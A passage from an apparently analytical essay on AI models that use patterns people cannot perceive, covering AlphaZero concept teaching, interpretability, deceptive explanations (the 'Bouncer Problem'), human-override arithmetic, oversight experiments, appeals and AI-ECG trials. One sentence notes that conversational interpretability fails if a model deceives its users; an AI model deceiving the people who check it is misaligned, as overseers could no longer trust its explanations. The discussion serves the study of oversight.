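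Some researchers try to teach people the pattern itself. Their best-known subject is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the program's representations and human chess concepts, although it had never trained on a human game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The team compared the representations along the continuation that it preferred with those along worse ones. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that used as few of the numbers as possible and satisfied

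v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the representations of the preferred and the worse positions, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. In the team's terms, v is a concept if it stands for a useful piece of knowledge.

The team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each candidate concept and tested it on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because positions from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than positions from human games did.

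Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
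|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which measures how far chance could have shifted it. But that split, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than they report.

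The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, although the team made that comparison when it trained the weaker program. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, concede that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players.

One concept involved provoking a small weakness near the opponent's king that later made it worthwhile to give up the queen. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on it before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster called one of the moves useful and part of the plan behind it "not natural". *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, also describes a player who had found AlphaZero's move in a position where AlphaZero chose space over material, but who missed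 a similar idea in a new position after the lesson. The preprint adds that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

Every piece on a chessboard is visible, so these concepts were unintuitive rather than imperceptible. The grandmasters could also test an idea by playing out the moves. A radiologist who studied a model's answers for a hundred X-rays would have no similar way to test them if she could not see the differences between the X-rays.

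### Copying a strategy, talking to a model and naming the unknown

People without a champion's training can also adopt a machine's strategy. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through networks whose links gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five candidates from the previous generation and chose one to copy, without knowing who was a machine.

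In the all-human populations, one person in 600 discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, it survived in every later generation, although the machines had played only in the first. Only about 30% to 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses in written descriptions of their approach. Some of the others had not adopted the strategy, so the figures can't be used to work out how many people used it without being able to state it. They do show that a population can keep a strategy that many of its members don't put into words. Keeping a strategy this way is enough to win points but not to appeal a decision, which requires a stated argument.

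In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models could teach people in conversation, adapting each explanation to what the user already knows. They also cite earlier work by Hewitt and colleagues that adds new words to a model's vocabulary. One such word might stand for what the model treats as a "good" answer, which can differ from what people mean by good. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation may miss important behaviour and is poorly suited to high-stakes checks if the model might deceive its users. The paper reports no test of whether people learn more this way.

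Naming a feature that people cannot perceive would let doctors and lawyers refer to it. But if only the model can detect that feature in a given scan, the name does not help a patient dispute the result.

A more modest aim is to detect that a concept is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by his distances to the two poles. He expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. If he goes below the surface, both shrink together, which he cannot explain without the concept of depth.

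One method compares human-defined concepts with features that another program extracts from the model's representation without using labels. Suppose two known concepts normally move in opposite directions, but an unnamed feature moves in the same direction as both. The researchers call this contradiction "frustration". The comparison gives more weight to differences that affect the model's prediction. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the weighted comparison distinguished the two, while an ordinary one did not. In tests with language and images, adding the missing concept made the relations among the known ones more consistent.

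The flat Earth example also shows a limit of the method. On a flat Earth, depth still helps predict whether a buried treasure is nearby, but it doesn't affect the two distances, so it causes no contradiction. A low frustration score therefore doesn't prove that people have all the concepts they need. The method also doesn't provide the missing word when the score is high.

### An Alzheimer's signal from inside a model

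Interpreting a model is most useful when it leads to something people can measure without the model. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, reports such a case in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It examined Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente had built to study chemical marks on DNA. With an added classifier, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

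Goodfire first tested what information the model's representation contained and found both the chemical marks and the length of the fragments. Finding information in a representation does not establish that the model uses it, as Glocker and colleagues showed for race. Goodfire therefore split the representation into separate features and traced which ones contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to the chemical marks but not to fragment length.

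The company then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. It selected 11 of 2,478 possible measurements using data from 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a different group. The AUC was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A classifier based on the chemical marks had an AUC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). These intervals overlap too much to establish which signal is better.

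Goodfire, in *Life Sciences*, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. The evidence is too limited to support that description. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer, so neither company is an independent check on the other. No independent group appears to have confirmed the result yet.

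If the signal holds up, it would still be a considerable gain for patients. A laboratory can measure the length of DNA fragments in a blood sample even though nobody can see it, so a patient could have another laboratory repeat the measurement, and doctors could argue about whether it should count. This isn't yet possible for the unexplained part of the racial signal in X-rays, because nobody has found a measurement to repeat.

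### A reason that one person cannot check

All these methods require access to the model or at least the freedom to query it many times. Most people who receive a decision have only the result and whatever reason comes with it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this situation to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but tells him it is because of his shoes.

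The proof divides features into those a provider can admit to using and those it wants to hide. The provider uses the hidden features to make the real decision about a person. It then finds a second classifier that uses only the permitted features and gives the same answer for that person, and explains that classifier instead. Such a classifier always exists. If the person was rejected, the provider can fall back on a rule that rejects anyone with exactly the same permitted features and accepts everyone else. Half of all possible classifiers that use only permitted features agree with the real decision in any single case, because each one that accepts the person has an opposite that rejects them.

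The person can check that the stated reason fits her data and matches the result, but not whether the same reason leads to the same result for everyone else. An honest and a dishonest explanation can therefore look identical to her, so she can't detect the deception from a single explanation. The proof does not mean that providers usually lie.

People can expose a false explanation by pooling their cases. Suppose the club turns away a 62-year-old and says that disguises are forbidden, but admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. If the two match on every permitted feature, the club must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that every classifier that relies on hidden features has at least one. Finding a pair may take many queries, which the provider can limit, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

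Le Merrer and Trédan measured the difficulty with records of 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small networks to predict credit risk and treated four features as hidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another customer's values changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only the entry for sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At those rates, a tester would need about 106 pairs in the first case and about 1,700 in the second to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.

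An individual is unlikely to assemble so many pairs, but a regulator or a consumer group might. Even they would struggle with X-rays, because no two patients have the same image and nobody can change the racial signal in an image without changing anything else.

An incoherent pair is also harder to interpret when the model uses a feature people cannot perceive. Suppose a hospital says it flagged a woman's scan because of a shadow on her lung, but it did not flag another patient with the same kind of shadow. The hospital may have concealed its reason, or it may have sincerely reported the only relevant thing its doctors could see, while the model used something else. The pair proves that the stated reason is incomplete, but we cannot tell from it whether anyone lied. An auditor with access to the model could at least test whether the shadow made any difference.

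### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the image regions that substantially influenced the output, and no others. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Like the bouncer's remark about shoes, a heat map can be plausible without being faithful, even if nobody intends to deceive.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two kinds of heat map for a network that recognises hand signs. The first kind closely followed the fingers, where a person would expect the evidence to be, while the second covered the whole hand and some of the background. When the researchers kept only the regions highlighted by the first kind, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average. The network had also used the rest of the hand, so the second kind showed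 more accurately what it relied on.

People can understand both of those maps because they can see a hand. When people cannot perceive the pattern, a faithful explanation may be as unhelpful as "all 1,000 of your measurements mattered slightly". A convincing explanation would have to mention something people recognise, such as a single high value, and would leave out nearly everything that determined the result. A clinic that chose between the two by asking patients which was clearer would probably choose the convincing one.

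## Experiments with human overseers and with appeals

If a hospital cannot explain a model's result in terms the patient can check, it may still promise that a doctor reviews every result or that the patient can appeal. Both safeguards depend on someone recognising when the model is wrong.

### When a second look lowers accuracy

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90 of every 100 cases. Its overseer cannot see the features it uses but feels she ought to do something, so she reverses one answer in ten at random. On average, she makes 9 of the 90 correct answers wrong and corrects 1 of the 10 wrong ones. That leaves 81 + 1 = 82 correct answers, eight fewer than if she had done nothing.

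In general, let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she catches, and h the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly reverses. Accuracy after her review is

a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

which is higher than a only if

c > h × a / (1 − a)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, this becomes c > 9h. If she wrongly reverses 5% of the correct answers, she has to catch more than 45% of the errors. If she wrongly reverses 12%, even catching every error won't make up for it. Overseeing a system gets harder as the system gets more accurate, because c must be more than 2.3 times h when the system is right 70% of the time, and more than 99 times h when it is right 99% of the time.

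Random reversals have a ratio of 1. An overseer who sees only the model's score may do no better. Suppose the score is calibrated, so that 60% of the patients rated 60% likely to be ill are ill, and the hospital treats everyone above 50% as ill. Even the model's least certain answers are then more likely to be right than wrong, so reversing them lowers accuracy on average.

A human overseer can improve on the model only if she has information it lacks, such as a blood test result or a report that a detector was tilted last week. She does not have to be more accurate than the model overall. Suppose the model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the 1,000 have had a second test that is right 95% of the time. The model is as accurate for those 100 as for everyone else, so it is right for 90 of them, while the test is right for 95. If she follows the test for those 100 and the model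 for the rest, the number of correct answers rises from 900 to 905. This small gain depends on her accepting the model's answers for the patients who have not had the test.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an illness is much worse than a false alarm, an overseer who changes many "healthy" results to "ill" could do some good even if accuracy falls. But the hospital could make that trade-off more consistently by lowering the model's cut-off for everyone.

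### Policies that assumed people could do it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed the official's discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He argued that they all assumed people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the research at the time suggested otherwise.

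Part of that research concerned automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People with this bias overlook problems that the system does not flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training and explicit instructions to check the system did not eliminate the bias. Officials who departed from the advice often made things worse. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

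He also mentions an exception. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. One plausible reason is that they also had the report itself to compare with the score.

Green argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. He thinks this makes human oversight difficult in general, because checking predictions is harder than making them. He would prefer that an agency show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit this evidence for public approval.

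In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, and divided the difference by the standard deviation to combine results from different kinds of tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

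When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same screens, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

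| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. With the hotel reviews, participants' final answers were four percentage points less accurate than the AI's, the same loss as reversing about 9% of its answers at random. This task is the closest in the set to an imperceptible pattern, because people can read every word of a review and still hardly tell a fake one from a real one.

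Neither an explanation nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the experiments. But results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The experiments also covered only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone.

### Doctors shown wrong answers

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in 2023. The team showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They did the first two cases alone and the next six with a model's assessment. Half of these assessments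 came from models that the team had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map for each assessment.

| Help given | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

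The heat maps for the biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. A clinician who understood such a map could have concluded that the model was not basing its output on the lungs. Yet the maps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, and even that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the lost points, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of them.

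A smaller experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, had a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

For *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* (2025), Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues asked 45 trainee and expert eye doctors to grade 120 retinal photographs as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. At least a week later, the doctors graded the same photographs in a new order, with grades from an AI that the researchers had described as highly accurate. The researchers had invented the AI and made 30% of its grades wrong by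 one level.

The doctors improved from 48.4% to 59.6%, but they would have scored 70% by copying every AI verdict. The override formula shows where they fell short. Because there are four possible answers, c must be the share of the AI's errors that the doctors replaced with the right grade, and h must be the share of its correct verdicts on which they gave a wrong grade.

| Doctors | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | c / h |
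|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 66.5% | 41.5% | 1.2 |
| Experts | 62.3% | 52.7% | 1.4 |
| All | 63.9% | 47.9% | 1.3 |

The experts and trainees needed a ratio above 2.3 to improve on an AI that is right 70% of the time. The experts rejected more of the wrong verdicts than the trainees did, but also more of the correct ones, so both groups were right about 59% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors overall did about as well as they had without it. They took slightly longer over those photographs, 9.3 seconds instead of 8.5, which suggests that something they saw made them hesitate. The experiment had no group that graded the photographs twice without AI, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The correct grades came from a separate test of each patient's field of vision, and a photograph may not always contain enough information to determine the grade.

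### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

Overseers can also fail when they see the problem clearly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

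The team first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. It then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the two kinds of AI. The screen showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, with plus and minus signs for how the AI rated each one. The team warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. It paid all the professionals according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much money that applicant had returned.

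The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair AI in line with such preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

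The pay may have contributed to this result, because someone who believed that men would solve more sums had a financial reason to accept a preference for men. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could provide such guidance for gender, which is shown on the screen, but a radiologist could not follow an instruction to override a model when it relies on race, because radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray.

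### From visible evidence to imperceptible patterns

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the tasks that researchers use in such experiments in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. They distinguish "emulation" tasks, where human judgement supplies the correct answer, such as whether a picture contains a horse, from "discovery" tasks, where something other than human judgement supplies it, such as whether a defendant was arrested again. Most studies use discovery tasks, in which a model may find patterns that people have missed. This makes the experiments more relevant to imperceptible patterns, although participants can usually see the evidence itself, such as a word in a review, a defendant's age or a shadow on a lung. Lai and colleagues add that experts seldom take part, and that researchers rarely say how far their results should apply to other tasks.

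How well the experiments apply to decisions based on patterns people cannot perceive depends on what the overseer has to judge. A model might detect pneumonia from a texture that nobody can see, while a radiologist recognises the disease from other signs in the X-ray. Because she has information of her own, the experiments with doctors are a reasonable guide. They suggest that she will catch some errors but will also defer to the model when she shouldn't.

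Oversight works differently when people cannot see what is being predicted. In the quiz by Dieck and colleagues on telling sex from retinal photographs, people averaged 54%, compared with the network's 82.9%. If these people had overseen the network, and their mistakes were unrelated to its own, they would have disagreed with 54% of its wrong answers and 46% of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.2. They would have needed a ratio above 4.8 to improve on the network, so with only the photograph to go on, they would have done best never to object.

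None of these experiments tested whether overseers would hold back in that situation. Some might interfere, as people seem to have done with the hotel reviews. Others might approve everything, and the review would then add formal approval without changing accuracy. Among doctors, deference seems more likely to me than interference, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study went along with biased models even when they had the patient's records and a revealing heat map.

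Dividing cases between people and a model may be more promising than having people review every decision. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors and a model on chest X-rays of possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier X-rays and the doctors on the difficult ones. Having the model read every X-ray first and sending its low-confidence cases to doctors gave better results than the model or the doctors achieved alone. The override formula helps to explain why a moderately good doctor can improve results on such cases. If a model is right only 60% of the time, the required ratio falls to 1.5.

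There is still little evidence for such arrangements. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain could easily be due to chance. If no doctor can see the sign that the model uses, the model would also have to pass its doubtful cases to someone with another source of information, such as a laboratory test.

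### What people ask for when they appeal

A person who appeals knows her own circumstances, which an overseer does not. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied what an appeal should involve by analysing 65 public submissions on AI ethics principles that the Australian government proposed in 2019. One principle was that people should have an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm that affected them.

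The submitters agreed that such a process should protect individuals and resemble the ways people already challenge human decisions, but they disagreed about what contestability is. They also wanted decision makers to make the process accessible and to settle practical matters, such as which decisions people can challenge. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the people most likely to be harmed by algorithmic decisions may want something else.

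They cite a survey in which Sarah Myers West asked 519 social media users directly about how platforms had removed their posts or restricted their accounts, through both human and automated review. Many of the 230 who had appealed had run into trouble. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and people complained of never receiving an answer. These problems have little to do with how a model works, so a company could fix them even if nobody understood its model.

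Lyons and colleagues also distinguish an appeal from "recourse", which means changing facts about oneself to get a different result next time. For example, a lender might tell an applicant which debts to pay off. Such advice assumes the original decision was correct, whereas an appeal can establish that the lender had the wrong data. A patient can't change a texture she can't see in her scan, but she may still be able to prove the hospital mixed up two scans.

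In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Yurrita argues that explanations should help people exercise their right to contest a decision, and that this requires explaining why an organisation developed the system and chose to use it, as well as explaining the outcome. The paper does not test this proposal, but it is well suited to features people cannot perceive. A patient who cannot check what the model found in her scan could still dispute the hospital's reasons for trusting the model.

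### Feeling fairly treated and getting an error corrected

Studies of perceived fairness measure how people feel about a decision process. Yurrita notes that research has found positive effects of explanations, but has mostly studied them in isolation. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The study may have missed a real effect, but its result should worry organisations that expect a human reviewer to reassure people.

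People might consider a procedure fairer because it includes a right to appeal, even if the reviewers rejected every justified complaint. Tests of explanations can also measure how people feel about a system without measuring whether its decisions are right. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

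None of these studies of appeals and perceived fairness measured how many wrong decisions were corrected on appeal. To measure this, researchers would need to know which decisions were wrong, for instance by planting errors or waiting for later outcomes. They would also need to include people who never appealed, because 40 successful appeals could correct most of the errors or only a small fraction of them.

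The override formula shows how appeals could work better than routine review. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. Half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, because they know that something in their record is false, but only 10% of the people with a correct decision do. The reviewer then receives 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. She does more good than harm if her ratio of c to h is above 90/50 = 1.8. If she reviewed every decision, the ratio would have to be above 900/100 = 9.

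This advantage comes entirely from what the appellants know. If a model misjudges people because of a feature they cannot perceive, those with wrong decisions may be no more likely to appeal than anyone else. About 10 of every 100 appeals would then be justified, and the reviewer would again need a ratio above 9. A patient can improve those odds only if she has information the model never received, such as a new symptom or another test result.

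## Clinical trials of tools that read signs doctors cannot see

A hospital can find out whether a model helps patients even if nobody can judge the model's reasons. Researchers run the model on every patient's recording and, as in a drug trial, randomly choose which doctors receive the output. The two groups of patients start out alike, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the output and what the doctors did with it.

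A trial has to compare everyone in both groups, whether or not they used what they were offered. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial by Hill and colleagues in England, in which a model selected people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, for testing. Doctors diagnosed this or a related disorder in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the testing group and 4.93% of those in usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. But people who turn up for a heart test may already have symptoms, so comparing them with everyone in usual care is misleading.

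### Labels from a better test

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists use it to detect abnormal rhythms and heart attacks, but they can learn little from it about how well the heart pumps. For that they use an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound scan of the heart. It measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat.

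Many patients have had both an ECG and a heart scan, so developers can label each ECG with the scan result and train a model to predict it. No cardiologist has to find a sign in the trace. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* reports that a 2019 model by Attia and colleagues detected a low ejection fraction with an AUC of 0.93 in a test on more than 50,000 ECGs. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that EchoNext, which looks for a wider range of heart defects, was trained on more than a million pairs of ECGs and scans. Labels can also come from later events, such as whether the patient died within three months.

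Cardiologists may be able to see some of these signs. In one test, EchoNext was right 77% of the time and cardiologists 64%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol*. If half of the ECGs came from sick patients, 64% would be better than guessing. Cardiologists reached 69% when they saw the model's score, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*, still worse than the model alone.

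### More diagnoses

The EAGLE trial, which Yao and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), randomised 120 American primary care teams. It covered 22,641 adults who had a routine ECG and no earlier diagnosis of heart failure. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* explains that the model scored every ECG, but only doctors in the intervention group received the results. Those doctors got an email suggesting an echocardiogram when the model flagged a patient. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, doctors who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not doing so received further emails. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection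 fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model on 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital. The trial randomised individual patients, all treated by non-cardiologists, and followed them for 30 days.

| | EAGLE, with AI | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, with AI | Taiwan, usual care |
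|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The increase in diagnoses was statistically significant in both trials. The repeated emails may have contributed to it in EAGLE, but the model clearly flagged patients who were more likely to be diagnosed. Doctors in the usual-care group never saw the flags, yet they diagnosed 14.5% of flagged patients, compared with 1.6% of all patients.

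The two trials seem to have achieved their gains differently. In EAGLE, doctors with the AI scanned more of the flagged patients than doctors in usual care did. If every diagnosis came from a scan, they found a low ejection fraction in about 39% of the flagged patients they scanned, compared with 38% in usual care. In Taiwan, doctors with the AI scanned slightly fewer flagged patients than doctors without it, but found a low ejection fraction in 34% of those they scanned, compared with 20%. Flagged patients in the AI group also saw a cardiologist more often (29.3% against 23.5%), so specialists may have chosen better whom to scan. Tsai and colleagues only looked at these consultations after seeing the data, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, doctors can use their knowledge of a patient's symptoms and history to act more selectively on an alert whose basis they can't see.

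Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these results with a Nigerian trial of 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers. With AI, doctors diagnosed 36% more cases (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra case for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial adds little evidence for the model, because its protocol gave every woman in the AI group an echocardiogram, which alone could have found the extra cases. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall result as high in the text but low in their table. The lower rating is easier to defend, because the doctors knew which group they were in and the three trials differed considerably.

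An earlier diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of patients in the AI group and 4.5% in the control group died within 30 days, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show that patients did better afterwards. HEART-AI, a trial of a modified EchoNext, will not show this either, because its main outcomes are the number of cases found and the time to a scan, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

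### Fewer deaths, without a full explanation

One trial, reported by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, did measure survival. It involved 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, and tested a model that uses a patient's ECG to predict death. In the intervention group, the doctor received a report and a warning if a patient's score was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier data.

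Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% of those in the control group died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which deaths occur over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval only just excludes it. If the effect is real, the alerts prevented about one death for every 143 patients whose ECGs the model analyzed. Most of the benefit was among high-risk patients, who also received more intensive care than high-risk patients in the control group.

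Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established how the alerts reduced deaths. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. About a tenth of the patients were at high risk, so if the groups were of equal size, one or two high-risk patients died from heart disease in the intervention group and about 19 in the control group. The whole intervention group had about 56 fewer deaths than the control group, so these patients account for only about a third of the difference.

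The warning also didn't name a disease. In the control group, high-risk patients died more often of heart attacks, but also of cancer and sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. A doctor who received a warning learned that the patient was in danger but still had to find out why. Part of the signal was familiar to doctors, because the score rose with age, heart rate and a standard warning score based on vital signs.

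*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. Thirteen members of the trial team may profit from sales of the model outside Taiwan's military hospitals, and its weights are a trade secret. An independent repeat of the trial would therefore be especially valuable.

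### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short ECG, which three algorithms check for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that researchers randomised 205 British practices with about 1.55 million patients. The practices with the stethoscope did not detect significantly more heart failure. They found 1,342 new cases and the others 1,984, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. That is 1.9 and 2.3 cases per 1,000 registered patients, so the crude detection rate was lower in the practices with the stethoscope.

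Doctors carried out nearly 13,000 examinations with the device in a year. Even if each was on a different person, they examined fewer than 2% of the patients registered at practices that had it. The algorithms may have been accurate, but they were used on too few patients to change the total. The device also has to improve on what doctors can do with an ordinary stethoscope, as the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out. Doctors can already feel an irregular pulse and listen for signs of heart failure.

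### What a flagged patient can be told

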